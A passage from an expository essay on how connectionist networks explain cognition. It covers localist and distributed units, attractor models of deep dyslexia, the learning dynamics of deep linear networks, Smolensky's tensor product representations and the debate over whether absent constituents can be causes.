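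The units also stand for letters and words, which readers obviously do learn. Because the role of each part is known, researchers can build two models that differ in a single feature, such as whether word units send activation back to letter units, and compare how well they fit the experiments. Grainger and Jacobs conceded that any model becomes less transparent as it becomes more complex, but thought that localist models offered the best compromise between clarity and precision.

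This answers Green, but it would not satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn. Grainger and Jacobs say that all the units work in the same way and that only a unit's position in the network determines its interpretation, so the unit for "work" has no part that means "w".

A weakness of the localist reply is that the modeller decides what the units stand for before the model has explained anything. Plaut and McClelland (2000), in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, a commentary on Page's defence of localist networks, argued that we learn more about why the mind is organised as it is by letting a network discover its own representations. They also considered localist models too flexible. For example, the age at which people learn a word affects how well they process it later, and Page's localist account needed three new assumptions to explain this. Without them, a localist model might well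 have shown no effect, so the approach could have accommodated either finding. In a distributed network, training determines the representations, and the modeller cannot adjust them independently.

So Plaut and McClelland accused localist networks of the fault that Green had found in distributed ones. Both sides have a point, because Green counted the weights while Plaut and McClelland counted the modeller's choices. Which count matters more depends on what the network learned from. The historian's network learned from the outcomes of uprisings, which were the facts it was supposed to explain, so its weights could be fitted to those facts. But if a network learns the correct pronunciation of words and psychologists then compare its mistakes with those of human readers, its weights have not been fitted to the human mistakes. A modeller could still try different network sizes and word lists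 until the mistakes matched, but this gives far less freedom than a thousand weights would. Step 5 of Green's argument is therefore much stronger against the historian than against a careful psychologist.

Learning is another difficulty for localists. When a reader meets the misspelling "Antartica", either the mind needs a new unit for it or the unit for the correct spelling should respond. Plaut and McClelland objected that the modeller has to decide how much mismatch to tolerate, and that in their experience this setting needs very careful tuning. Localist networks can generalise from one case to similar ones, but they traced this ability to the distributed patterns that feed the localist units. Page's theory did not explain where those patterns come from.

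### Taking units to be neurons

Green preferred to treat units literally as neurons instead. We would then know what units correspond to and where to find them, and a single unit would not need to stand for a belief, just as a single neuron does not. Green therefore recommended that connectionists use only units, connections and rules that are consistent with what we know about neurons. According to Goldsmith, O'Brien favoured this recommendation in the commentary *The role of implementation in connectionist explanation* (1998). Green answered O'Brien within a week in *Problems with the Implementation Argument*.

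But most networks would fail the test. Green relied on a 1986 chapter by Francis Crick and C. Asanuma, which listed five properties that units typically have and neurons rarely or never do, and two that neurons have and units rarely do. The most important mismatch is that a typical unit, like every input unit in the symmetry network, excites some units and inhibits others, which few if any neurons in the mammalian brain do. The philosopher Paul Churchland, a leading supporter of connectionism, added that connections in these models change sign during learning, which connections in the brain do not seem to do. The 1986 learning procedure also requires errors to be sent backwards, which no known neuron does. Plaut and McClelland replied that more realistic learning procedures achieve the same result.

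Opie (1998), in *Connectionist modelling strategies*, thought Green had overlooked a third possibility between literal models of the brain and mere instruments for prediction. Networks could be idealised models, like a physicist's frictionless surfaces and perfectly spherical planets. Opie drew on the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's argument that good models in physics can even contain fictions. One of her examples is a model of a laser that includes a box labelled "damping". The model gives the right results without describing the laser's walls, which are known to damp the light.

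Green had no objection to idealisation, provided that connectionists eventually put back what they had left out. Even on Cartwright's view, some of the model's properties must belong to the thing it models, and connectionists had not said which. Adding friction to the model of a frictionless surface also improves its predictions, whereas Green reported that networks typically stop learning and generalising properly when each unit can only excite or only inhibit. If so, the networks' success depended on the unrealistic assumption that one unit can do both, so that assumption was not a harmless simplification.

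A connectionist might say instead that each unit corresponds to a small group of neurons, which could easily both excite and inhibit. Green replied that a group of neurons could equally well correspond to a symbolic rule, since Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that a few idealised neurons can compute the basic operations of logic. Anyone who proposes such groups needs evidence that the brain contains them.

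In 1998, Green could find little hard evidence that neurons in any particular connectionist arrangement produce any aspect of thought. There is more now. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) cites trained networks whose units have similar properties to single neurons in visual, auditory and prefrontal cortex and in the hippocampal region. Researchers have used such models to design stimuli that maximally excite particular neurons. In one case, networks that learned to keep track of their position from their own movements arrived at the same mechanism as the brain. These results are the kind of independent evidence that Green said was missing, and they support units as a type, though they do not show that a model needs 326 units rather than 350.

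*Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function* (1992) argues that looking at single hidden units reveals very little about what a network does, and that recording from single neurons has the same problem. If that is right, a network could meet Green's demand in full, with a real neuron for every unit, and we would still not understand how it works. The historian would be in the same position with 72 causes of revolution that were real but impossible to make sense of.

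## The connectionist standard: explanation by principles of the whole network

Many connectionists would say that the historian was wrong to look for a theory among the units. Goldsmith argued against Green that "theories are put forward by scientists, not by models." On this view, a network is a tool for developing and testing ideas, and the theory consists of the statements in the researcher's article. Those statements use terms such as "attractor" and "gradient descent" (changing the weights in small steps that lower the error), which describe what a whole network does as it learns or settles on an answer. If a model works as well with 350 units as with 326, the number of units is not part of the theory.

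Seidenberg had anticipated this reply in 1993 with a distinction between descriptive and explanatory theories, borrowed from the linguist Noam Chomsky. A descriptive theory summarises and extends the one set of results it was built around. An explanatory theory derives many results from the facts of a particular task and a few principles that researchers have independent reasons to accept. Seidenberg's example was a network that he and McClelland had trained to read aloud. Traditional accounts held that readers use one mechanism for words that follow the spelling rules and another for exceptions such as "pint". The network used a single mechanism for both, and for made-up words, and stored no entry for any word. Some of Seidenberg and McClelland's claims came directly from general connectionist principles. Others emerged only from working with the model, such as a link between how common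 a word is and how much the consistency of its spelling matters.

Gradient descent is independently motivated in the sense that nobody invented it to explain reading, but this is no evidence that brains use it. Goldsmith thought connectionists had partly brought this criticism on themselves by making so much of their networks' resemblance to brains. Goldsmith defended the theories by placing them at Marr's level of the algorithm, where they need no claims about neurons.

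### Deep dyslexia

Goldsmith's main example was deep dyslexia, in which people lose part of their ability to read after brain damage. These patients may read "river" as "ocean", a semantic error. Nearly all of them also make visual errors, such as "sandals" for "scandal", and mixed ones, such as "skirt" for "shirt". It is hard to explain why these errors occur together. If we drew a diagram of reading with a separate box for each stage and attributed each type of error to damage to a different box, we would expect many patients to make only one type.

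In 1991, Hinton and Tim Shallice trained a network to turn the spellings of 40 short words into meanings. Each meaning was a pattern over 68 units labelled with properties such as "has legs" and "found on farms". Damaging the trained network in almost any single place produced all three types of error. But this was only one network, and any of its arbitrary details might have been responsible. In *Deep Dyslexia* (1993), Plaut and Shallice tried to find out which details mattered.

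Their explanation relies on attractors. The network computes a meaning over several steps. Its meaning units exchange signals with a group of "clean-up" units, which keeps changing the meaning units' activations. An attractor is a pattern of activations at which the changes stop, and towards which nearby patterns move. Its basin is the set of starting patterns that end at it, much as rain falling anywhere in a valley ends up in the same lake.

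Even a single unit can have two attractors. Suppose its only input is twice its own previous output, which it puts through an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1:

next x = tanh(2x)

If x starts at 0.1, it goes to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85 and settles near 0.96. If it starts at −0.1, it settles near −0.96. The border between the two basins is at zero. If damage adds a constant input of −0.2, the border moves to about 0.2, and x goes to the negative attractor even when it starts at 0.1.

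In the reading network, each known meaning is an attractor in a space of 68 dimensions. "Cat" and "cot" look alike, so they first produce similar patterns over the meaning units, and training shapes the basins so that each word still reaches the right meaning. If damage shifts the border between basins, "cat" may fall into the basin of "cot". Similar meanings also lie close together, so a disturbed pattern for "cat" may end at "dog". The same damage can therefore cause both visual and semantic errors.

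This explanation includes some semantic interpretation, because the attractors stand for the meanings of words and the modellers labelled the 68 meaning units by hand. But it assigns no meaning to any intermediate or clean-up unit, so it doesn't meet the symbolist standard, which requires an interpretation of the steps in between.

### Changing everything except the attractors

Plaut and Shallice rebuilt the original network and designed five others. They removed between 5% and 70% of the connections in one pathway at a time, repeating each removal 20 times with a different random selection of connections. If the resulting pattern was close to the meaning of one word and clearly further from all the others, they counted that word as the response. Otherwise they recorded no response. The table gives the percentage of wrong words that were of each kind after damage to the connections leaving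 the input units.

| Network | Visual | Mixed | Semantic | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the original | 30 | 37 | 25 | 9 |
| No direct links between meaning units | 47 | 15 | 17 | 22 |
| Fewer hidden units, every possible connection between layers | 53 | 14 | 10 | 22 |
| Clean-up before the meaning units | 45 | 23 | 21 | 11 |
| No separate clean-up units | 44 | 21 | 15 | 20 |
| Clean-up units and feedback to earlier units | 45 | 17 | 19 | 19 |
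| Words chosen at random | 30 | 6 | 12 | 52 |

If the networks had guessed at random, over half of their errors would have been unrelated words, but the actual figure was never above 22%. The densely connected network made few semantic errors, but they were still about half as common as unrelated ones, compared with less than a quarter as common under random guessing. In the network without direct links between meaning units, damage closer to those units raised the share of semantic errors from 17% to 37%. This share also varies between patients.

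The mixture of errors persisted when Plaut and Shallice used a more biologically plausible learning procedure, when they added a second network to turn meanings into speech sounds, and when they changed the words. The networks also made a type of error that Plaut and Shallice had not looked for. One patient had read "sympathy" as "orchestra", presumably by way of "symphony". Psychologists had generally assumed that such errors needed two separate impairments, but the networks made them after only one.

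The best evidence for attractors comes from the exceptions to this pattern. In the network that did its clean-up before the meaning units, damage to the connections after the clean-up produced almost no wrong words. The network usually gave no response, because no later attractor could turn the disturbed activity into a word. Stronger attractors also led to more responses, both right and wrong. With 30% of the input connections removed, the densely connected network got 38% of words right and gave a wrong word for 32%. A sparsely connected network with weaker attractors got 22% right and gave a wrong word for 12%.

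Plaut and Shallice stopped short of calling attractors necessary for the pattern. They also found that one of the 1991 results was less general than it had seemed. The original network made more mixed errors than its separate rates of visual and semantic errors would predict, but only some of the new networks did. This is a good answer to Green's complaint that modellers protect the details of their networks from refutation by leaving them out of the theory, because Plaut and Shallice changed the details and found that some mattered.

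McLeod, Plaut and Shallice (2001) later extended the account to people without brain damage. An attractor network reproduced a paradoxical pattern of errors that people make when reading degraded words, which suggests that attractors may play a part in normal reading too.

### A law of learning that interprets no unit

Attractors help to explain how a trained network behaves. For the order in which a network learns things, connectionists can offer an equation. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer whose units simply output their weighted sums. If x is the input, the network predicts

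ŷ = W₂W₁x

where W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights into the hidden and output layers. The network receives an item, such as a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose, and learns to predict its properties, such as moving, flying or having petals.

A standard technique called singular value decomposition separates the links between items and properties in the training data into independent patterns, each with a strength s. One pattern contrasts the animals, which move, with the plants, which have roots. Another contrasts the bird with the fish. The first is stronger because it accounts for more of the data. Let a(t) be the strength with which the network has learned a pattern by time t. If learning is slow, the weights start out small and random, and the inputs are uncorrelated, then

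a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a₀ is the tiny starting value and τ sets the speed of learning. This curve is S-shaped, with a long flat stretch followed by a rapid rise. The time it takes to get within a₀ of the full strength is approximately

t = (τ/s) ln(s/a₀)

The time is inversely proportional to the strength, apart from the logarithm, which changes slowly. For example, if a₀ is 0.001 and the two patterns have strengths of 4 and 1, the network learns the stronger one in about 2.1τ and the weaker one in 6.9τ. By the time it has learned the stronger pattern, it has learned only 6% of the weaker one.

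The hidden layer causes this order, even though it does not let a linear network compute anything new. Without the hidden layer, the time is τ ln(s/a₀), which gives 8.3τ and 6.9τ for the two patterns, and the network would have learned about 87% of each by 2.1τ.

This is an explanation of the kind that Hempel and Oppenheim described. We can deduce from the law, the strengths and the starting conditions that the network will distinguish animals from plants before it distinguishes birds from fish. Researchers have long argued that infants also learn broad distinctions first. The law also predicts a temporary mistake. At one stage the network has learned that a salmon is an animal but not that it is a fish, so it increasingly predicts that salmon can fly, and later unlearns this. Saxe and colleagues proved that a network without the hidden layer never makes this kind of mistake. Children also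 hold some false beliefs that nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones.

The deduction makes no assumption about what any hidden unit stands for, and the law does not determine it. Suppose one hidden unit responds only to the contrast between animals and plants, and another only to the contrast between birds and fish. We can replace their activations h₁ and h₂ with (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2 and adjust the weights to match. Each unit then responds to a mixture of the two contrasts, but the outputs and the whole course of learning stay the same. Which version we get depends on the random starting weights.

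### Learning mechanics

A linear network cannot learn even the symmetry task, so its laws would be of limited interest unless similar laws held for more realistic networks. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a general theory is emerging. They call it learning mechanics because they want it to explain how training changes a network's weights, much as mechanics in physics explains how forces move objects. It would mostly predict averages over many weights and examples, and they say it should not try to describe everything.

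Connectionists count linear networks among the cases that mathematicians can solve exactly. For realistic networks, the best-known regularities are scaling laws. Within a family of networks, the error on new data falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data or the amount of computation. If the error is proportional to N^(−0.1), where N is the number of training examples, ten times as many examples reduce the error by about 21%. Researchers have measured such exponents many times but cannot yet reliably predict them from the data and the architecture.

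Another regularity, less famous but better understood, concerns the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step. Suppose the error is ½hw², where w is the only weight and h is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent then replaces w with (1 − ηh)w. If η is 0.1 and h is 19, each step multiplies w by −0.9, so w swings from side to side but approaches the minimum at 0. If h is 21, each step multiplies w by −1.1, and the swings grow. The weight converges only if h is less than 2/η, which is 20 here.

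In experiments with three network architectures, the steepest curvature followed a simple rule despite the huge number of weights. When the networks were trained on all the examples at every step, the curvature rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stayed there. Theorists have since explained why training does not become unstable. When the weights start to swing, the swings push the network towards flatter regions. This explanation applies to nonlinear networks and does not refer to what they have learned.

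Learning mechanics also has practical uses. Theorists studying very wide networks worked out how to adjust the learning rate and starting weights to a network's width. Engineers can therefore tune the learning rate on a small model and use it for a large one.

Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be the physics of neural networks. They compare mechanistic interpretability, which explains trained networks by their internal parts and computations, to biology. They hope that learning mechanics will explain why particular mechanisms form during training. It could also test interpretability researchers' assumptions, such as that networks represent meaningful properties as directions in the space of activations. In return, interpretability would supply findings for the theory to explain. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning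 on its own, and they expect to need interpretations of a network's parts as well. Their position is more modest than that of Goldsmith, who offered general principles as the theory itself.

### Can any finding refute these claims?

Green thought that claims about a general kind of network were too vague to refute, but evidence can at least count against the attractor account. Three patients made semantic errors but no purely visual ones, which Plaut and Shallice considered possibly the strongest evidence against their account. They suggested that the patients might have noticed their visual errors and suppressed them, since two of them often defined words they could not say. They also suggested that these patients might have been extreme cases, since the same type of damage affects individual networks differently. Plaut and Shallice admitted that neither suggestion was fully satisfactory,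 and that the theory could not hold in its strongest form for every patient who reads only by way of meaning.

The account needed these suggestions because it is not compatible with every result, though a follower of Popper might see them as excuses. It would be refuted if a substantial group of patients read only through meaning, did not censor their answers, and made only semantic errors. A damaged network that made the same mixture of errors without attractors would also count against it, because it would show that the mixture does not need them.

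The account has done less well with quantities. In seven patients, between 25% and 95% of failures were wrong words rather than no response. In the networks, that share exceeded 30% for only one of 19 types of damage. Plaut and Shallice attributed the difference to incidental choices, such as the tiny vocabulary and the rule for what counted as a response. They may be right, but then their theory predicts which errors occur together and not how often patients make them.

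The model may also be able to accommodate too much. Most deep dyslexic patients read concrete words better than abstract ones, but CAV, a patient with a reading disorder, did the reverse. The model can produce either result, depending on where the damage is. Plaut and Shallice replied that the model also predicts that a patient's visual errors should tend to be words of the type the patient reads better. CAV's visual errors were indeed more abstract than the words on the page.

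The learning law is a theorem about linear networks, so no experiment could refute it for a network that satisfies its assumptions. But experiments could show that it fails when applied more widely, for example if nonlinear networks with small starting weights often learned weak patterns before strong ones, or if infants distinguished birds from fish before animals from plants. People do learn names at a middle level, such as "bird", more quickly than broader ones, such as "animal". Saxe and colleagues pointed out that naming comes later in development than the distinctions infants make before they can speak, and showed that in some environments the middle level has the strongest patterns. If researchers could choose the environment after seeing the result, though, the law would fit any order of learning, so to test it properly they need to measure the patterns in children's experience first.

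Some of the predictions are very precise. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, and some of the items form a category. Its members always have certain properties, while any other combination of item and property occurs half the time. If K is the number of members and F the number of these properties, Saxe and colleagues calculated that the network can learn the category only if

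KF / √(1,000 × 1,600) > 1

With 40 members and 40 properties, the result is 1.26, so the network should learn the category. With 30 of each, it is 0.71, so the network should not learn it at all. Green's objection fails against a prediction like this. But the prediction is about networks, and we need separate evidence that it holds for people.

### One particular network

The 1991 study shows that general principles leave out effects that appear in one trained version of a network but not another. After Hinton and Shallice damaged the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, their network could still read 75% of the words for foods, but no more than 34% of the words in any other category. The effect did not appear when they damaged a second version of the network in the same way, trained from different random weights.

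Both versions had attractors, and both had learned the same words by gradient descent, so none of these principles explains the difference. To find out why the food words survived, we would have to examine what the clean-up units in the first network were doing. The learning law is similarly limited. It predicts when a network will learn to distinguish animals from plants, but not which hidden units will represent the distinction. We learn even less about the inside of a network from scaling laws. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that such a law may summarise how networks behave without giving a complete causal mechanism.

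A connectionist psychologist can reasonably treat the food effect as an accident of one training run, because the theory is about what such networks have in common. A symbolist wants the accident itself explained, because the damaged network read "ham" correctly by some sequence of steps, and the theory does not explain what those steps meant. An engineer deciding whether to trust a particular language model has more reason to agree with the symbolist, because whether it is trustworthy may depend on features that another training run would not have produced.

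## Smolensky's middle position: symbols in patterns, causes in units

Paul Smolensky tried to give each side part of what it wanted. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) hypothesized that a network that reads "ham" has two descriptions, one in terms of words and meanings and one in terms of units and weights. Both describe the same process, but only the second is exact. He admitted that it was "far from clear" whether networks were powerful enough for high-level thought.

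### Subsymbols

For Smolensky, what a symbolist would represent with one symbol corresponds to a pattern of many subsymbols, which are the activities of single units. The units may still have meanings, but finer ones than ordinary words have. For example, Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to form the past tense of English verbs. We would describe its task with words such as "go" and "went", but its units stood for properties such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", which concern how the mouth forms successive sounds.

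Smolensky expected this because a unit only adds up its inputs and transforms the total. A symbolic program can use simple meanings because it performs complicated operations on them, but in a network of such units the complexity has to be in the meanings. If each unit stood for a word and activation spread between related words, the network might explain why some words come to mind faster than others, but it could not judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

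Pylyshyn once suggested finding the pattern for coffee in such a network by subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. Smolensky accepted the suggestion and worked out that the remainder would include features such as a burnt smell, hot liquid, and brown liquid touching porcelain. If we started with a can of coffee instead, the porcelain would be missing. The network therefore has a family of similar patterns for coffee rather than a single one, and it can treat them alike because of what they share. In a symbolic expression, by contrast, the word "coffee" is the same whether it follows "cup with" or "can with".

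### Rules that hold approximately

A physics student may solve a problem by consciously applying one rule after another, while an expert sees the answer at once. Smolensky thought symbolic programs describe the student well. He hypothesized that no description of the expert's intuition in terms of ordinary concepts is complete, formal and precise.

The symbolist standard requires that reading the network's next state always gives the same result as applying a rule of reasoning to its present state. On Smolensky's hypothesis, any symbolic description of intuition will fall short of it in at least one of three ways. The description may leave some states uninterpreted, its rules may be too vague to apply exactly, or the two results may sometimes differ.

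Smolensky compared symbolic models to classical mechanics and subsymbolic models to quantum mechanics. Newton's laws are very accurate for a thrown ball but fail for an electron in an atom. Quantum mechanics explains why they work where they do, and they remain useful there. A Pascal program is different, because the machine code that carries it out does exactly what the program specifies.

One of Smolensky's examples was a network that answered questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if we increase one resistance. It represented each quantity as rising, falling or staying the same. Ohm's law says that voltage equals current times resistance. If current and resistance both rise, the voltage must rise too, but if one rises and the other falls, the voltage may rise, fall or stay the same. Of the 27 possible combinations, the law allows 13. The network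 had units for permitted combinations, each of which pushed the rest of the network towards its combination, but no unit for Ohm's law itself.

Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, this network always reaches the right answer. Its larger decisions also come in essentially the same order as the steps of a rule-based program. But if the question contains contradictory information, a rule-based program may derive anything from it, while the network settles on an answer that satisfies as many of the constraints as possible, even if this violates Ohm's law.

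The symbolic description therefore predicts the network's behaviour in the first case but not the second. Smolensky and a colleague built the knowledge into the network by hand, so the example shows that rules can emerge approximately from units, but not that they do so in people or in trained networks.

Smolensky also said that if symbolic programs gave exact and complete accounts of intuition, networks would merely implement those programs, and this would be "a genuine defeat" for the connectionist approach.

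### The tensor product representation

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection about "Mary-subject" and "Mary-object" with a general way to write structures as patterns. We first describe a structure as a set of fillers in roles. In "cats chase dogs", for example, cats fill the role of subject. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the vectors for the fillers, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the vectors for their roles, then

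structure = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

The sign ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. If the filler and the role each have two numbers, the result is a table of four numbers, which a network can store as the activations of four units.

Here is a small example that leaves out the verb. Let

cats = subject = (1, 1)/√2

dogs = object = (1, −1)/√2

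An animal and a role can share a vector without confusion, because the filler determines the rows of the table and the role determines its columns. The four units then have these activations:

| Pattern | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats as subject | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Dogs as object | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |
| **Sum: "cats chase dogs"** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
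| Dogs as subject | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| Cats as object | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| **Sum: "dogs chase cats"** | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Written as matrices, the two sentences are [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and [[1, 0], [0, −1]]. To find out who is doing the chasing, we multiply the matrix by the subject vector, an operation called unbinding:

[[1, 0], [0, 1]] × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1)/√2 = cats

[[1, 0], [0, −1]] × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, −1)/√2 = dogs

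This works because the subject vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to the object vector. Multiplying the first sentence by it gives cats × 1 + dogs × 0, so the object drops out. If the object vector were (1, 0) instead, it would not be perpendicular to the subject vector, and we would get cats × 1 + dogs × 0.71. Smolensky proved that we can still recover each filler exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. We then need a different vector for unbinding, in this case (0, √2), which gives 1 when multiplied by the subject vector and 0 when multiplied by the object vector.

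No single unit in the example stands for cats, dogs, subject or object. The upper left unit is on for both sentences. The upper right and lower left units are zero for both, because their two contributions, ½ and −½, cancel. Only the lower right unit differs between the sentences, and its sign depends on which animal has which role.

The same units can represent "cats chase cats", as [[1, 0], [1, 0]], and "dogs chase dogs", as [[1, 0], [−1, 0]]. A network that can form and add tensor products can therefore represent all four sentences with these units.

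Representing two facts at once is harder. Adding the matrices for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" gives [[2, 0], [0, 0]], and so does adding those for "cats chase cats" and "dogs chase dogs". Fodor and Pylyshyn had raised this problem with their sentence about John, Mary, Bill and Sally.

Smolensky discussed it for pairs of letters and showed that narrower roles can help. In our example, we could use the role "chaser of dogs" and represent it with the vector for dogs. The first pair of facts then adds up to [[1, 0], [0, −1]] and the second to [[1, 0], [0, 1]], so we can tell them apart. Narrower roles no longer need the huge number of units that Fodor and Pylyshyn calculated, because tensor products build the patterns for these roles from patterns the network already has.

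Complexity still has a price. If each filler and each role has ten numbers, a simple structure needs 100 units, and using that structure as a filler in a larger one takes 1,000. (Whether trained networks arrive at anything like tensor products without being built to is a separate question, which McCoy and colleagues later tested.)

### Can an absent constituent have effects?

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin (1991) argued in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, first published in 1990, that Smolensky's solution does not work. They stipulated that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened" (quoted in Aydede, *Language of Thought*). To token an expression is to produce an actual instance of it. The word "cats" meets this condition in "cats chase dogs", because nobody can write the sentence without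 writing the word.

The tensor product does not meet it. The pattern for cats as subject has ½ on all four units, but when the network represents "cats chase dogs", no unit has an activation of ½. Guarini (1996) made the same point about "Jack loves Jill" in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*. The vector for Jack might occur inside the vector for the sentence, but only by accident.

The objection runs as follows:

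1. Constituents explain a step of thought only if they help to cause it.
2. Only something that is actually present can cause anything.
3. When a network holds a tensor product representation, the constituents are not present.
4. The constituents therefore explain nothing, and the units do all the work.

Similarly, if someone pays £50 into an empty bank account and then takes it out, the balance is zero. A machine that checks only the balance will treat the account like one that has never been used. The deposit helped to produce the balance, but it is not a part of the balance that could have effects of its own.

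A related complaint is that we can break a vector down in many ways. For example, [[1, 0], [0, 1]] is also the sum of (1, 0) ⊗ (1, 0) and (0, 1) ⊗ (0, 1), neither of which has anything to do with our vectors for cats and dogs. Guarini replied that we could also cut "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". We don't, because the system that uses the sentence is built to divide it at the spaces, and a tensor product network is built to divide its vectors into particular fillers and roles. This is a good answer to the complaint, but it does not make the constituents present in the vector.

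Premise 3 is correct for our example, so a defender of Smolensky has to challenge one of the first two. Aydede noted that Fodor and McLaughlin treated it as obvious that a process can respond to constituents only if they are present, and did not argue for it. Our four units give some reason to doubt this. To exchange subject and object, we only have to reverse the signs of the two units in the right-hand column. This turns [[1, 0], [0, 1]] into [[1, 0], [0, −1]], so "cats chase dogs" becomes "dogs chase cats". The same operation turns the second sentence back into the first and leaves "cats chase cats" unchanged. It gives the right result for all four sentences without extracting the vector for cats or dogs.

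A trained network can do something similar. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, used one network to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" into patterns over 13 units. A second network then learned to turn the pattern for each active sentence into the pattern for its passive form, "Michael is loved by John". It trained on 75 of the 125 active sentences and then got all 50 of the others right, which it could not have done by simply memorising its examples. Chalmers conceded that people do not need to see more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive, so the experiment is not a model of how we learn it.

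The compression method differed from Smolensky's, but the experiment bears on the same premise. A connectionist can take it as evidence that a process may respond to constituents that are not separately present. Chalmers granted that if the network had needed to take each sentence apart first, it would essentially have been implementing a symbolic process.

A symbolist can reply that only the 13 activations caused anything, and that we just describe the result in terms of John and Michael. Fodor and McLaughlin had also considered such mechanisms. In a passage Chalmers quotes, they said that showing the mechanisms are possible misses the point, because a theory has to explain why thought must be systematic. This demand differs from the one in premise 1.

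### Is it a symbol system after all?

Even if absent constituents can have effects, it is unclear which side this supports. Guarini concluded that tensor product networks are a real alternative to symbolic systems, because symbolic theories require the constituents to be present. Aydede concluded nearly the opposite. On Aydede's view, the symbolist theory requires complex representations to have a systematic structure and processes to respond to it, but how the structure is physically stored is a matter of implementation. If Smolensky's networks meet both conditions, they are symbolic systems of a new kind. *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (Fodor, 1997) also described Smolensky's vectors as encoding classical trees, the branching diagrams that linguists draw for sentences.

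This is partly a dispute about the word "symbolic", but it exposes a difficulty for Smolensky. The coffee example suggested that constituents are approximate and vary with context, but in our tensor product, cats have the same vector in every role, and unbinding recovers it exactly. If every operation on these vectors also matched a rule exactly, as the sign reversal does, we would have a complete symbolic account of the network, which would be a defeat by Smolensky's own standard.

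Smolensky therefore needed a different kind of processing. The structures would have useful symbolic descriptions, but the network would operate on them by satisfying many weak constraints at once, as the circuit network did. Rules would describe this processing only approximately.

Fodor and McLaughlin argued that a lack of precision does not discredit the symbolic description. They pointed out that moving from chemistry to physics also gives more precise predictions, and nobody concludes that chemistry is illegitimate. Guarini replied that when a computer departs from its program, the reason is a hardware fault, whereas in the kind of network Smolensky had in mind, the symbolic description would be incomplete even if every unit worked perfectly.

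### Separating cause from explanation

In work published in 1995, Smolensky later answered the causal objection by arguing that units and weights cause the behaviour, while symbols explain it. In our example, reversing two signs would cause the change, and the explanation would be that subject and object have changed places. Smolensky could then accept that absent constituents cause nothing but reject the first premise, that constituents explain a step only if they help to cause it.

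When asked what makes the symbolic description an explanation if it does not identify a cause, Smolensky came closest to Hempel and Oppenheim's view that explanations are deductions. We can deduce from the description that the network will answer "cats" when asked for the subject. But we can also reason in reverse, and deduce from the answers "cats" for the subject and "dogs" for the object that the network's four units were at 1, 0, 0 and 1. The answers cannot explain the activations, because they came later. This is the same problem as the flagpole and its shadow. If explanations are only deductions, Smolensky cannot say which of the two deductions is an explanation.

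### The cause that fits the effect

Christopher Green, whose objections to hidden units we met earlier, and the psychologist John Vervaeke proposed a solution in 1996. They thought that Smolensky had no need to take causes away from symbols, and based their argument on Yablo's account of proportional causes, which has four conditions:

- The cause is adequate: it would have produced the effect.
- It is enough: the effect needed nothing further.
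- The effect is contingent on it: without the cause, the effect would not have happened.
- The effect requires it: anything less than the cause would not have produced the effect.

Suppose a bridge collapses because a steel bolt snapped suddenly. "The bolt snapped" is too general, because a slow break would not have shaken the bridge enough to bring it down. "The steel bolt snapped suddenly" is too specific, because a zinc bolt that snapped suddenly would have done the same damage. The proportional cause is that the bolt snapped suddenly. All three phrases describe the same event, so we can choose between them only by asking what would have happened if the bolt or the break had been different.

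Green and Vervaeke applied this to someone who decides to pour milk. The decision corresponds to a particular brain state, but other brain states could have realised the same decision, and the person would still have poured the milk. The decision is therefore the better cause of the pouring. Now suppose neuroscientists have a machine that responds only to that brain state. The decision might have occurred without setting off the machine, so the brain state is the better cause of the machine's response.

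To try this on our network, imagine that it controls an arm that points to a picture of the right animal when we ask for the subject. With activations of 1, 0, 0 and 1, unbinding gives (0.71, 0.71), and the arm points at the cats. If the first activation had been 0.9, the result would have been (0.64, 0.71), which is still much closer to cats than to dogs, so the arm would have pointed at the same picture. The exact activations are therefore more specific than the action required. "Cats chase dogs" is also too specific, because "cats chase cats" would have had the same effect. The proportional cause is that cats are the subject.

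Suppose instead we want to know why the arm's first motor received a signal of exactly 0.64. The fact that cats are the subject is not adequate for this effect, because it is equally compatible with a signal of 0.71. The proportional cause is now the set of activations. On Green and Vervaeke's view, then, symbolic states can cause meaningful actions and unit-level states can cause particular movements, without either account replacing the other.

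This also gives Smolensky a better reply to Fodor and McLaughlin. The network can be in the state of having cats as the subject even though no separate part of it is a pattern for cats. If this state is proportional to the action, it is a cause despite the missing pattern.

### Explanations that leave out the mechanism

The philosopher Andy Clark had proposed a less demanding answer in 1993, in response to an argument that distributed networks leave no room for beliefs. Clark accepted that beliefs do not cause actions in any straightforward way, but held that they can still explain them. "The match lit because it was struck" does not describe the chemistry of burning, but it is a good explanation because the match would not have lit if nobody had struck it.

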